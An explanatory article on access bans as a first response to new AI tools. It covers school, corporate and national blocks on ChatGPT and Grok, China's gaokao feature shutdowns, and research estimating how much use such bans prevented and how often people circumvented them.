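# The effectiveness of access bans as a first response to new AI capabilities

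## What an access ban is, and the bans of 2023

An access ban is a rule or technical block that stops a group of people from using an AI tool for any purpose. Such bans became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes essays, computer code and answers to questions, in late November 2022. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to CNN (2023). By then the two largest school districts in the United States had blocked it. Banks, technology companies and the Italian data protection authority followed over the next few months. The practice also spread to many less well-known organisations. A survey by the network equipment maker Cisco found that 27% of organisations had at least temporarily banned public generative AI tools, OODA Loop reported.

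The school blocks and the Italian one were short-lived, but school districts imposed new bans in 2026. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 New York City barred student-facing AI up to eighth grade for the school year. Los Angeles went further, with a one-year moratorium (a ban with a stated end date or review date) on generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Whether a ban is a sensible first response to a new capability depends on how much use it prevents and how much it harms the people who lose the tool.

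### What counts as an access ban

An access ban blocks a tool whatever the user's purpose. Amazon instead restricted particular uses in January 2023, when a company lawyer told staff not to share confidential information, including code they were working on, with ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Warns Employees to Beware of ChatGPT*. Staff could still ask the chatbot about anything else, though press lists from 2023 tend to put Amazon's rule next to outright bans. Walmart tried both approaches in turn. Its technology arm blocked ChatGPT after "activity that presented risk to our company", wrote guidelines for using such tools, and then reopened the site on the company network, according to a memo described in Huff's *Walmart Leaked Memo Warns Against Employees Sharing Corporate Information With ChatGPT*.

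An age limit shuts out only people below a certain age, while a duty on the developer changes the product or the company's conduct without taking away users' access. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ended up requiring both. Its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set the terms for lifting its ban, contains nine measures for OpenAI. The company had to publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models, give them a tool to object, and stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for that training. It also had to ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age and turn away minors. Since anyone can type in a false age, the Garante also wanted OpenAI to submit a plan by the end of May for proper age verification.

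The bans by New York's schools, Samsung and Italy do not fit the categories neatly. New York's schools could ask for an exemption, and the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, later pointed out that YouTube, Netflix and Roblox were on the same list of restricted sites. Samsung barred AI chatbots on company devices but told staff only to keep company information out of them on personal devices, so it combined an access ban with a rule on uses. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) explains that the Italian order was legally about data. The Garante temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by cutting off its users there. All three still count as access bans because, where the block applied, an ordinary user could not open the tool for any purpose.

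### The main cases and their dates

Accounts of these bans disagree on dates, mostly because the decision, the announcement and the cut-off fell on different days. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. New York's education department confirmed its own block on 3 January 2023, the date used in Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* and most later accounts. But a department spokeswoman, quoted in Government Technology's *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT*, said the block began in December, after schools had asked for it. The end date usually given, 18 May 2023, is even less certain. On that day Banks, in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, promised to encourage teachers and students to explore the technology, but he gave no date for removing the filter.

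Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, adopted its decision to block ChatGPT on 30 March 2023 and announced it on 31 March (ANSA, *Privacy watchdog blocks ChatGPT for illegal data harvesting*, 2023). L'Unione Sarda's *ChatGpt is unreachable* reports that OpenAI suspended the service overnight. The timing of the suspension is probably why some studies date the ban to 1 April. Italians regained access on 28 April (Chan, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, 2023).

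Samsung sent its memo on 28 April 2023, and the ban took effect on 1 May. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) and *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) both report that the ban covered the Device eXperience division, which makes phones and appliances. According to Jo, the leaks that prompted it had happened in the chip division. Jo also reports that the chip division told staff in a notice not to use the tools for work, but Kim reports that it cut back their use sharply without banning them. The Device eXperience division began allowing ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 12 June 2026, according to *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026). The chip division had not yet set a date for doing so.

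The start dates for JPMorgan Chase and Apple are the dates of press reports, so the restrictions may be older. The end dates are less certain. JPMorgan began giving staff its own version of ChatGPT in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023) described Apple's restriction as covering some workers. That restriction had lapsed or loosened by November 2026 at the latest, since *Apple employee AI budgets cut to reduce costs* (AppleInsider, 2026) describes employees who rely on outside AI tools and have to spend less on them.

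| Who | Tool and reach of the block | Stated reason | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles schools | ChatGPT, on all district networks and devices | Academic honesty, pending a risk/benefit assessment | December 2022 | No firm date; superintendent considering a looser policy in August 2023 |
| New York City schools | ChatGPT, on school networks and devices, with exemptions on request | Harm to learning; safety and accuracy of content | December 2022; confirmed 3 January 2023 | 18 May 2023 (change of approach) |
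| JPMorgan Chase | ChatGPT, for staff worldwide | Compliance limits on third-party software | Reported 22 February 2023 | No firm date; in-house version from July 2024 |
| Italy | ChatGPT, for all users in the country | Breaches of EU privacy law | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 |
| Samsung, phone and appliance division | Generative AI tools, on company devices | Leaks of confidential data | 1 May 2023 | 12 June 2026 |
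| Apple | ChatGPT and the coding tool GitHub Copilot, for some staff | Fear of leaks | Reported May 2023 | No firm date; outside tools in use by November 2026 |

The familiar story that everyone panicked and then gave in within months fits New York and Italy well and Los Angeles roughly, but not the employers. Samsung, for example, kept its ban for a little over three years.

### Deciding before the evidence

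A "first response" here means a decision that officials or managers make before anyone has evidence of a tool's effects. Los Angeles is the clearest example. The district blocked ChatGPT "preemptively", in Chalkbeat's word, while it assessed the risks and benefits. No particular incident prompted JPMorgan to act, a person familiar with the matter told CNN. New York's spokeswoman stated as fact that the tool "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills", but she did so about five weeks after its release, before anyone could have followed a class using it for a full term.

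Samsung and the Garante had more evidence. Samsung knew that its engineers had uploaded confidential material, but not whether any of it had reached other users. The Garante had found, among other things, that OpenAI gave people no proper notice and had no age check. These findings concerned OpenAI's compliance with the law and did not establish how the chatbot affects its users. Both also presented their bans as provisional. Samsung told staff that it was "temporarily restricting" the tools until it had security measures ready, and the Garante issued its order as an urgent step pending an investigation.

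Acting early can be reasonable, because an administrator can undo a network filter in an afternoon, while a term of copied homework is harder to put right. Banks wrote that the initial caution was justified, but also that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. But Chicago and Prince George's County, Maryland, left ChatGPT open while they reviewed it. A ban meant to buy time should therefore be compared with a review without a ban, rather than with doing nothing.

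### Four aims, four tests of success

Officials and managers gave these bans quite different aims, and the same ban can fail by one standard and pass by another.

A ban meant to stop cheating should be judged by whether students hand in less work written by a chatbot and, more fundamentally, whether they learn more. Blocking a chatbot on school laptops does little to reduce cheating if students use it on their phones at home to write essays. Chalkbeat noted on the day New York announced its ban that students could still reach the site on other devices and networks.

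The right measure of a workplace ban meant to protect secrets is how much confidential material reaches outside servers, not how often staff use AI. The ban has worked if staff switch to an in-house tool, but not if they switch to their personal phones, where the company probably can't see what they share. The main thing to measure in workplaces is therefore employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not allowed (unapproved use, often called "shadow AI").

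For a privacy regulator, the main test of a ban is whether the developer changes its conduct. The Italian ban could in principle have succeeded even if every user in the country had found a way around it, as long as OpenAI still wanted to operate legally in Italy again and met the conditions.

Gaining time is the hardest aim to evaluate, because success depends on what people did with the time, such as whether Los Angeles finished its assessment or Samsung built a tool that its staff wanted to use. A ban could succeed or fail at this aim regardless of how much use it prevented.

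### How much use a ban prevents

Three quantities determine how much use a ban prevents. *Coverage* is the share of a group's use that takes place where the ban applies, such as on school devices. *Circumvention* means reaching the banned tool in spite of the block, for instance through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. *Displacement* means moving the same activity to a place, device or tool that the ban does not cover. Together they give:

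**use prevented = coverage × (1 − share circumvented) × (1 − share of the rest displaced)**

As an invented example, suppose that a district's students would make 100 requests to a chatbot in a week, 40 of them on school devices or the school network. Coverage is 40%. Students get 4 of those 40 requests (10%) past the filter, which blocks the other 36. They make half of the blocked requests on a phone instead and give up on the other half. The ban has prevented 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.18, or 18% of use. The remaining 82 requests include 60 outside the ban's coverage, 4 that got past the filter and 18 that moved to phones.

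In this example, coverage limits the share prevented to 40%, even with a perfect filter. If nobody circumvented the filter, the share prevented would rise only from 18% to 20%, while cutting displacement from 50% to 25% would raise it to 27%. An administrator who spends the budget on a better filter may therefore be improving the least important of the three terms.

The formula is only an accounting tool, and it leaves things out. Its terms are not independent, because wider coverage leaves people fewer places to move to and gives them more reason to look for a way around the ban. It also assumes that a ban has no effect on use outside its reach, which is doubtful. A ban may lead people to think the tool is improper, or it may publicize the tool. Banks counted over 1,000 news articles about New York's block. The formula also treats all uses alike, although pasting in one trade secret can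 matter more than writing a thousand routine emails.

### How researchers estimate the effects

Measuring a ban's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. The best evidence on the 2023 bans comes from natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control affects one group but not a similar one, allowing a comparison between them. Italy's ban suits this method because it came suddenly and applied only in Italy. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses the ban to study over 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, comparing Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards.

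Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected one over the same period. With invented numbers: if the share of Italian programmers active on a given day falls from 40% to 37%, while the share in the other countries falls from 42% to 41%, the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 2 percentage points (3 minus 1). The two groups need not start at the same level. As an equation, leaving out terms for weekday patterns and trends over time, Kreitmeir and Raschky's version is

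Yᵢₜ = βDᵢₜ + αᵢ + λₜ + εᵢₜ

where Y is the output of user *i* on day *t*, and D is 1 for Italian users on the first four working days after the ban and 0 otherwise. The term α absorbs lasting differences between users, such as skill, λ absorbs whatever affected everyone on that date, and ε is noise. The number of interest is β, the effect of the ban.

This comparison assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ban. Easter was the obvious threat to that assumption, as Good Friday fell on 7 April. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore compared Monday 3 to Thursday 6 April with the same days a week earlier. They also dropped each comparison country in turn to see whether the result depended on it.

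β is an average over every Italian user in the sample, including those who had never used ChatGPT and those who kept using it through a VPN. GitHub Copilot and rival chatbots also stayed available throughout. β could therefore be small even if the ban had a large effect on the people who actually lost the tool.

Studies of learning usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread, because raw points on different tests mean different things. If a test has an SD of 10 points, a gain of 2 points is an effect of 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. The conversion is imperfect because the same 2 points will look like a bigger effect in a class of very similar students, where scores are less spread out.

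## Where a block is placed and what it reaches

A ban's coverage depends first on where the block is placed. A request to a chatbot travels from a phone or laptop through a local network and an internet provider to the developer's servers. A block at any of these points can cut off access. The developer can also switch off a single function and keep the rest of the service running. Blocks closer to the developer generally reach more people, but fewer institutions can impose them.

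| Point of control | Who acts | What the block checks | What stays open | What else it can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The school or employer that owns it | The site or app, sometimes the user's login | Personal devices | Ordinary software with AI features |
| Local network | The school or employer that runs it | The site's address | Mobile data, home connections | Harmless uses of the same site |
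| Internet provider | A government, through the providers | Often just the domain name | Foreign connections; the same tool inside another site | Harmless uses of the same site |
| Developer's service | The developer, often under legal pressure | Country, account or age | Rival tools | Visitors to the country; adults who fail an age check |
| One function | Several developers at once | The kind of request and the time | The rest of each tool; developers who do not take part | Legitimate uses of that function |

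### Devices and local networks

Los Angeles enforces its 2026 moratorium mainly on the device. According to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, filtering software called Lightspeed blocks any website or app categorised as an AI tool on district Chromebooks, and the district has a comparable tool for tablets. Staff therefore do not have to list every chatbot by name, though a new one presumably gets through until someone categorises it.

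The filter also applies when a student signs in to a district profile on a family laptop. According to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026), a student who doesn't sign in can use any chatbot, and the district has no policy yet on what students do on their own devices. Teachers can still use AI on district devices.

In 2023, New York used a network filter alongside its block on devices. A network filter also blocks the chatbot on a student's own phone, but only while the phone is using the school's Wi-Fi rather than mobile data. The city allowed exemptions, so a school could have the block lifted, at least if its staff knew to ask. Chalkbeat reported that schools could get access if they planned to study the technology behind the chatbot. Banks later wrote that this arrangement let principals and teachers use the tool but also signalled fear.

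Filters of this kind block a whole site even when the objection is to only some of its features. In March 2026 the Boulder Valley School District in Colorado blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices because of two new or pending features, a group chat and an adult mode, according to Axios' *BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns* (2026). A district official said that the group chat could lead to bullying and that staff had no way to monitor it. The block also cut students off from the site's other features.

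### AI inside other software

Blocking a web address works best when the AI tool has its own address, as ChatGPT did in January 2023. By September 2026, generative AI was also part of software that schools had used for years. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) lists the design features of Canva and PowerPoint, some translation and read-aloud tools, and Google Search, which summarises results by default. Google's chatbot Gemini can also appear when students search on school Chromebooks, according to *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Axios, 2026).

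A school's network filter usually can't block AI-written summaries in Google's results without blocking the whole search engine. Most websites encrypt their traffic, so the filter can detect that a laptop is connecting to Google but not whether the page that comes back contains a summary. Software on the device can inspect the page itself, but someone has to write a rule for each feature and update it whenever the company redesigns the page.

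Los Angeles dealt with the search summaries by telling students not to interact with them. As Klein points out, students can't easily "unsee" an answer at the top of the page. The district had already had trouble with AI in the browser. *A Google tool exposes weaknesses in schools' AI policy* (Jones, 2025) describes a Los Angeles English teacher whose struggling students suddenly began getting A's on tests. He suspected cheating but couldn't work out how they were doing it until a student showed him Google Lens, a visual search tool that Google had recently made easier to use in Chrome, where students could open it from a toolbar icon. This is one teacher's suspicion about a few students, but it illustrates why a list of forbidden websites may miss the tool students use.

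A district that filtered strictly enough to remove all generative AI would take translation and read-aloud tools away from some of the students who most need them. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, raised a similar objection in comments to Axios, citing students with special needs and those learning English. Victor Lee, a Stanford education researcher whom Klein interviewed, thinks districts that announce a "ban" probably mean they are turning off chatbots and tools that write a student's essay or solve a maths problem. Such a ban is much narrower than the announcements suggest, and is probably about as much as a filter can enforce.

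Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that favours restrictions, told Klein that giving up on a ban because AI is in everything is "lazy". She has a point about search summaries, which are a poor substitute for a chatbot that will write a whole essay. Google's AI Mode is a harder case because it works much like a chatbot but is part of the search engine.

An account setting may work where a filter can't. In 2026 Google added a Gemini tab to Google Classroom, a learning platform with more than 150 million users. The tab makes flashcards and practice quizzes and helps with writing assignments, according to Education Week (2026). A school that relies on Classroom can hardly block its address, but the tab appeared only in districts that had already given students access to Gemini or Gemini Notebook, and Gemini stayed off in districts that had switched it off for students.

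The developer decides what such settings cover, which is their weakness. Once a district turns Gemini on, its administrators can't stop students from discussing personal or mental health problems with it, according to the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media. When critics objected to the AI features in Google Search, the company told PBS News that parents can turn Search off, but doing so means losing the whole search engine to avoid an AI summary. Google now plans to give schools an "on/off" switch for AI, Education Week reports. If the switch covers search, it would close a gap that the districts' own filters could not.

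### Internet providers and the Grok blocks of January 2026

A government can cut off a foreign chatbot without the developer's cooperation by ordering internet providers to block it. The cheapest method uses the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a website's name into its server's numerical address. The provider's DNS server returns either no address for the banned site or the address of a warning page. Users can get round this by switching to another company's DNS server, such as Google's or Cloudflare's, or by using a VPN.

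Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026. Grok has its own website and app, but people can also use it inside X, Musk's social network. In 2025, xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Ng and Tarigan (2026) report in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* that users were soon turning photographs of real women and children into sexualised images without their consent. Ashri (2026) writes in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* that Reuters counted 102 attempts to manipulate photos with Grok in ten minutes on 2 January.

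Malaysia's communications regulator tried warnings first. According to TRP's *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026), it sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards, and X's replies on 7 and 9 January mainly described how users can report abuse. Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026) reports that the regulator considered this insufficient to prevent harm. Grok had meanwhile limited image generation to paying users, which critics said did not solve the problem.

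Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems. Ashri notes that the minister did not say which of Grok's services the block covered or how long it would last. Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January, when its telecommunications regulator told providers to block Grok nationwide, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*.

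The blocks were incomplete from the start. When Ashri's newspaper, Kompas, tried Grok at 7 a.m. on 12 January, it answered questions both on its own site and on X. In Malaysia, TRP found that providers had blocked Grok's site and app but that it still worked through X. TRP attributed this to a VPN or a different DNS server, but that explanation came from Grok itself, which is not a reliable source on how its users connect. Grok probably worked on X because nobody had blocked X. Providers that filter by domain name can't block a chatbot inside a social network without blocking the whole network.

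The Philippine block also left Grok available on X, although some people who used the X app saw connection errors. Customers of the provider Globe who tried to open Grok's website got a security warning, with a certificate that belonged to Globe's blocking page, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026). This suggests that Globe was redirecting them, as it had done with visitors to unregistered cryptocurrency exchanges.

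eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) concluded that the DNS blocks had proved ineffective almost immediately, but its evidence included a post from Grok's own account. The journalists' tests are better evidence. They show that the gaps existed, though not how many people used them.

The blocks may also have disrupted X itself. After the announcement, Ashri reports, many Indonesian users complained that direct messages on X had stopped working, and some had trouble posting comments. Nobody showed that the block was the cause. It is clearer that people who lost access to Grok's site also lost its text chatbot, though the governments' complaint was about images.

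All three governments restored access within about three weeks. By then X had announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. eWeek, citing the Guardian, reported that the separate Grok app could still produce explicit images. X's new rule applied within the social network, which the governments had not blocked, while their blocks nominally covered Grok's own site and app.

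The Philippines lifted its block first, on 21 January. Its cybercrime agency said the developer had promised that Grok would no longer manipulate images, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that an agency official said the agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied. Malaysia followed on 23 January, two days after X's representatives met the regulator to discuss safeguards, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator said X had confirmed that the required measures were in place, but did not say what they were.

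Indonesia kept Grok blocked until X made a written commitment. On 26 January its minister said Grok would stay blocked until the government was certain of its compliance (Bernama, *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance*, 2026). On 1 February the ministry announced a conditional return (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). ANTARA reports that X had sent a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter enforcement and a procedure for handling incidents, and that the ministry kept the right to block Grok again.

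The blocks were weak barriers, but they may have worked better as pressure on the company. X answered Malaysia's notices by pointing to its reporting tools, but within a few weeks it had changed the product and made specific promises. It is hard to say how much the three blocks contributed to this, because Britain's media regulator had also opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying global revenue, and the EU, India and France were scrutinising Grok too.

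### The developer's own service

In 2023, OpenAI responded to an order from Italy's privacy regulator by withdrawing ChatGPT from the country, so internet providers did not have to block it. A developer can estimate a request's location from its internet address, so it can refuse requests from a whole country, whatever device or local network people use. Changing the DNS server does not get around such a restriction, but a VPN can. The restriction also blocks foreign visitors, because it depends on where people connect from.

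This kind of block depends on the developer complying. OpenAI complied quickly in Italy, but X initially responded to Malaysia's demands by describing its reporting tools. When a developer responds that way, the regulator has to turn to internet providers or the courts.

Developers can also restrict access by account, as with the district setting for Gemini, the restriction of Grok's image generation to paying users, and age limits. In August 2025 OpenAI barred children under 13 from ChatGPT and required a parent's permission for users under 18, while Anthropic required users of its chatbot Claude to be at least 18, according to Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025). Anthropic's rule formally excluded even a 17-year-old university student. But many educators told Axios that they had no way to stop children from using ChatGPT on their own devices.

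### One function, switched off for everyone

Chinese companies took a much narrower approach during the 2025 gaokao, the national college entrance exam, which about 13.4 million students sat that June. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours, according to *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised photos but would not answer questions about a photographed exam paper. Kimi rejected every image, while Doubao would still identify a landscape, according to *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (City News Service, 2026).

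It is unclear whether anyone ordered the shutdown. NTU's *It’s time our exams caught up with the future* (2025) calls it voluntary but says that many people thought it was coordinated. AsianFin's *China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test* (2025) attributes it to the companies' fear of regulators and scandal, since three government bodies had announced a crackdown on exam-related scams a week earlier.

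The run-up to the 2026 exam supports that explanation. On 26 May, a ByteDance representative told reporters that Doubao would suspend photo-based problem-solving, although the company had not yet received an official notice. Staff at Tencent and the AI company iFlytek also expected restrictions, City News Service reports. Three days later, state television reported that every major platform it had contacted would apply controls during the exam, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). The platforms would still answer everyday questions, but homework apps for schoolchildren would stop answering questions during exam hours. The government may not have needed to issue a formal order, especially since ministries had already held a joint conference on exam security that spring.

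Several things made the shutdown enforceable. A handful of companies run the most popular chatbots in China, and all of them need to stay on good terms with the government. The exam lasts only a few days, and candidates sit it at set times, so the companies could schedule the shutdown for those times without working out who was a candidate. They also had to disable only one main function, the quickest way to get an answer from a picture of the exam paper. Test centres already ban phones, and the authorities use signal jammers and software to detect suspicious behaviour, so the shutdown only had to deal with cheating that got past these measures.

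This also makes it hard to tell whether the shutdown prevented any cheating. AsianFin noted in 2025 that there was no publicly reported case of anyone using AI to cheat in the gaokao, so there was no known problem to measure an improvement against.

The block mostly hurt university students, many of whom had their own final exams that week. One complained online about having to download ChatGPT again because the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek would not accept pictures, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025). AsianFin notes that foreign models could still answer exam questions. The companies also could not switch off open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer.

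A school district could not deal with copied homework this way. Students write essays at all hours throughout the school year, and developers can't switch off essay writing without taking it away from everyone who drafts letters and reports for work.

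## How far users get round national blocks

No public count exists of people who used ChatGPT in countries where it was blocked or not offered. Researchers have looked for indirect signs, such as searches for VPNs and the wording of scientific abstracts. Some of these signs come from Italy, where people lost a tool they already used and got it back after four weeks. Others come from China, Russia and Iran, which OpenAI never included in its list of supported countries.

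National blocks are now fairly common. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) counted 23 countries that restricted at least one of five AI services in April 2026. The count is rough, since a block by one internet provider can be mistaken for a national one. It also leaves out countries that the developers themselves exclude.

The most common workarounds disguise the user's location. People use VPNs and Tor, a free network that passes traffic through several volunteers' computers. Other workarounds rely on someone else's access. OpenAI at first required both a phone number and an internet address from a permitted country, and Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, describe a market that soon emerged to supply both, along with ready-made accounts and intermediary servers that relay users' requests. Italians faced fewer obstacles because many already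 had accounts and OpenAI enforced only "a basic geoblock", according to TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban*.

### What Italians searched for

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of a study of the Italian ban, compares Italy with other EU countries on Google searches about VPNs and the number of Tor users. It uses a variant of the synthetic control method, which in its basic form combines other countries into an artificial Italy that tracks the real one as closely as possible before the ban. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the ban.

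The variant, called generalized synthetic control, works in two steps. It first uses the other countries to estimate the shared ups and downs behind the data, known as factors. It then uses Italy's own figures from before the ban to estimate how strongly Italy responds to each factor. Leaving out the terms for fixed differences between countries and dates, the prediction for Italy on day *t* is

Ŷₜ = b₁f₁ₜ + b₂f₂ₜ + …

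where each *f* is a factor and each *b* is Italy's sensitivity to it. The effect on that day is Yₜ − Ŷₜ, the actual figure minus the predicted one. Unlike difference-in-differences, this allows countries to react differently to the same event, such as the release of a new model. But Kreitmeir and Raschky had only about 15 working days before the ban from which to learn how Italy usually behaves.

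On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52.2 points above the prediction. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points over the working week. These are points on Google's index, which sets the busiest moment in the period at 100. They don't measure the share of Italian searches that were about VPNs, or the share of ChatGPT's Italian users who got round the block.

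The number of people using Tor through "bridges", entry points that Tor does not list publicly, rose by about 10%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that Italians preferred bridges because they are harder for firewalls to identify. That explanation is doubtful because a bridge hides Tor use from the local network, not from the website being visited. OpenAI enforced the Italian block on its own service, so a bridge should have offered no advantage over ordinary Tor.

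The search figures are better evidence that people wanted to get round the ban than of how many did. Some people who search for a VPN never install one, and others are only looking up a word from the news. People who already had a VPN did not need to search. Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret the decline in searches as a sign that users soon got round the ban, and they use this to explain why the dip in developers' output was brief. But searches would also have declined if people had given up or moved to another chatbot.

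In the 2024 version, Kreitmeir and Raschky call this evidence "tentative" and move it to an appendix. They could not get daily figures for actual VPN use, and they point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. People may therefore have got round the ban mainly at home.

VPN companies published much larger figures. AtlasVPN announced a 400% increase in VPN traffic from Italy. TechRadar repeated the figure and added that Italians were searching for the word "VPN" 600 times more, but Google's search index runs only from 0 to 100 and could hardly show such a rise. AtlasVPN's figure is best treated as marketing, because it comes with no starting level or comparison with other countries, and the company had an interest in reporting a large increase.

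### ChatGPT in scientific abstracts

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy estimated use more directly. They took scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. The classifier uses all the words in an abstract, including those that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve" and "intricate", and those they tended to avoid. It averages four standard statistical models' estimates of the probability that ChatGPT helped with the text, and counts an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average is above 50%.

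The classifier correctly labelled about 97% of the biology and medicine abstracts kept out of its training data, and 94% of those from arXiv, a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. These tests are somewhat artificial, because ChatGPT had polished the test abstracts with the same kinds of prompt as the training ones. A harder test used 70 papers whose authors had declared using AI for writing and 70 older papers from the same journals. A version of the classifier trained on those journals got almost 99% right, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, missed about three quarters of the AI-assisted abstracts.

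Bao and colleagues then applied the classifier to about 234,000 preprints (papers posted before peer review) from bioRxiv and medRxiv, and to a sample of about 106,000 from arXiv. They estimate that by August 2023 scientists had used ChatGPT in 12.6% of new preprints. The figure was 11.07% for countries with legal access and 22.29% for China.

Their abstract also gives use as "7.7% higher" in restricted countries, without making clear whether this is a relative difference or one in percentage points. Only percentage points fit the other figures. A relative difference would put use in restricted countries at about 11.9%, but over 80% of the preprints from those countries came from China, so the group's average would be around 17.8% even if nobody in the others had used ChatGPT. A gap of 7.7 percentage points would put it at about 18.8%, which makes use in the restricted countries roughly 70%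 higher in relative terms. The abstract of the version published in *Quantitative Science Studies* has the same ambiguous wording, and Price (2025), in *Journal Article*, reproduces that abstract.

The gap also varies by field. Over the whole study period, to March 2024, it was 7.9 points in biology and medicine but only 2.2 points on arXiv, after adjusting for subject and month.

Bao and colleagues checked whether the classifier was mistaking non-native speakers' English for ChatGPT's by running it on preprints from before ChatGPT's release, when nearly every positive result must have been an error. In biology and medicine, it flagged 2.35% of preprints from restricted countries and 2.01% from unrestricted ones. On arXiv, it flagged 2.77% and 4.45% respectively, so false positives there were more common for unrestricted countries. Neither difference is big enough to explain the gap. The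 classifier also detects only help with writing, so the study would understate use in unrestricted countries if researchers in Britain or the United States used ChatGPT mainly for code while researchers in China used it to polish their English.

The most serious rival explanation is demand for help with writing English. A chatbot that writes fluent English is more useful to a scientist who finds English difficult, so use in China might have been even higher without the restriction. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use in the restricted ones. This comparison helps, but it relies on the assumption that scientists in the unrestricted Asian countries wanted ChatGPT as much as scientists in China did.

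Other evidence also suggests that demand in the region was very strong. According to the news report *LLMs' impact on science*, a later study found that after researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions began using AI, they nearly doubled their submissions to two preprint servers and increased their submissions to arXiv by over 40%. With a benefit that large, a restriction could deter many people and still leave use higher than in English-speaking countries.

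Most of the restricted preprints came from China, which also limits how far the result generalises. Almost all the rest came from Russia and Iran. The estimate for the non-Chinese group was also higher than that for open countries, but it rests on far fewer papers. Chinese scientists had lived for years behind the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites, and some of them must already have had a VPN when ChatGPT appeared. A paper with several authors needs only one who can reach ChatGPT, so the share of papers with AI-assisted abstracts may be higher than the share of scientists who got round the restriction.

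The restriction may have slowed people down at first. For the period from ChatGPT's release to 5 February 2023, Bao and colleagues found no gap in use between restricted and other countries in biology and medicine. On arXiv, use was 2.1 percentage points lower in restricted countries, but the difference was not statistically significant. It grew to 2.5 and 2.9 points, and became significant, when they classified papers by the country of the first or last author alone. Much of this could be classifier error, since the classifier also flagged a smaller share of preprints from those countries, by 1.7 points, among papers from before ChatGPT existed. The later rise in use is at least consistent with a growing market in workarounds.

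Legal Chinese chatbots can't explain the gap as of August 2023, because the first major one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public only at the end of that month. They may account for some of the later use. The study is therefore good evidence that the restriction failed to keep scientists' use low, but weaker evidence for its stronger conclusion that the restriction did not reduce use at all.

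### How one block can weaken others

China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) tracks about 419,000 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, the number of people in the sample who posted on an average day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier figure, all of whom must have used a workaround.

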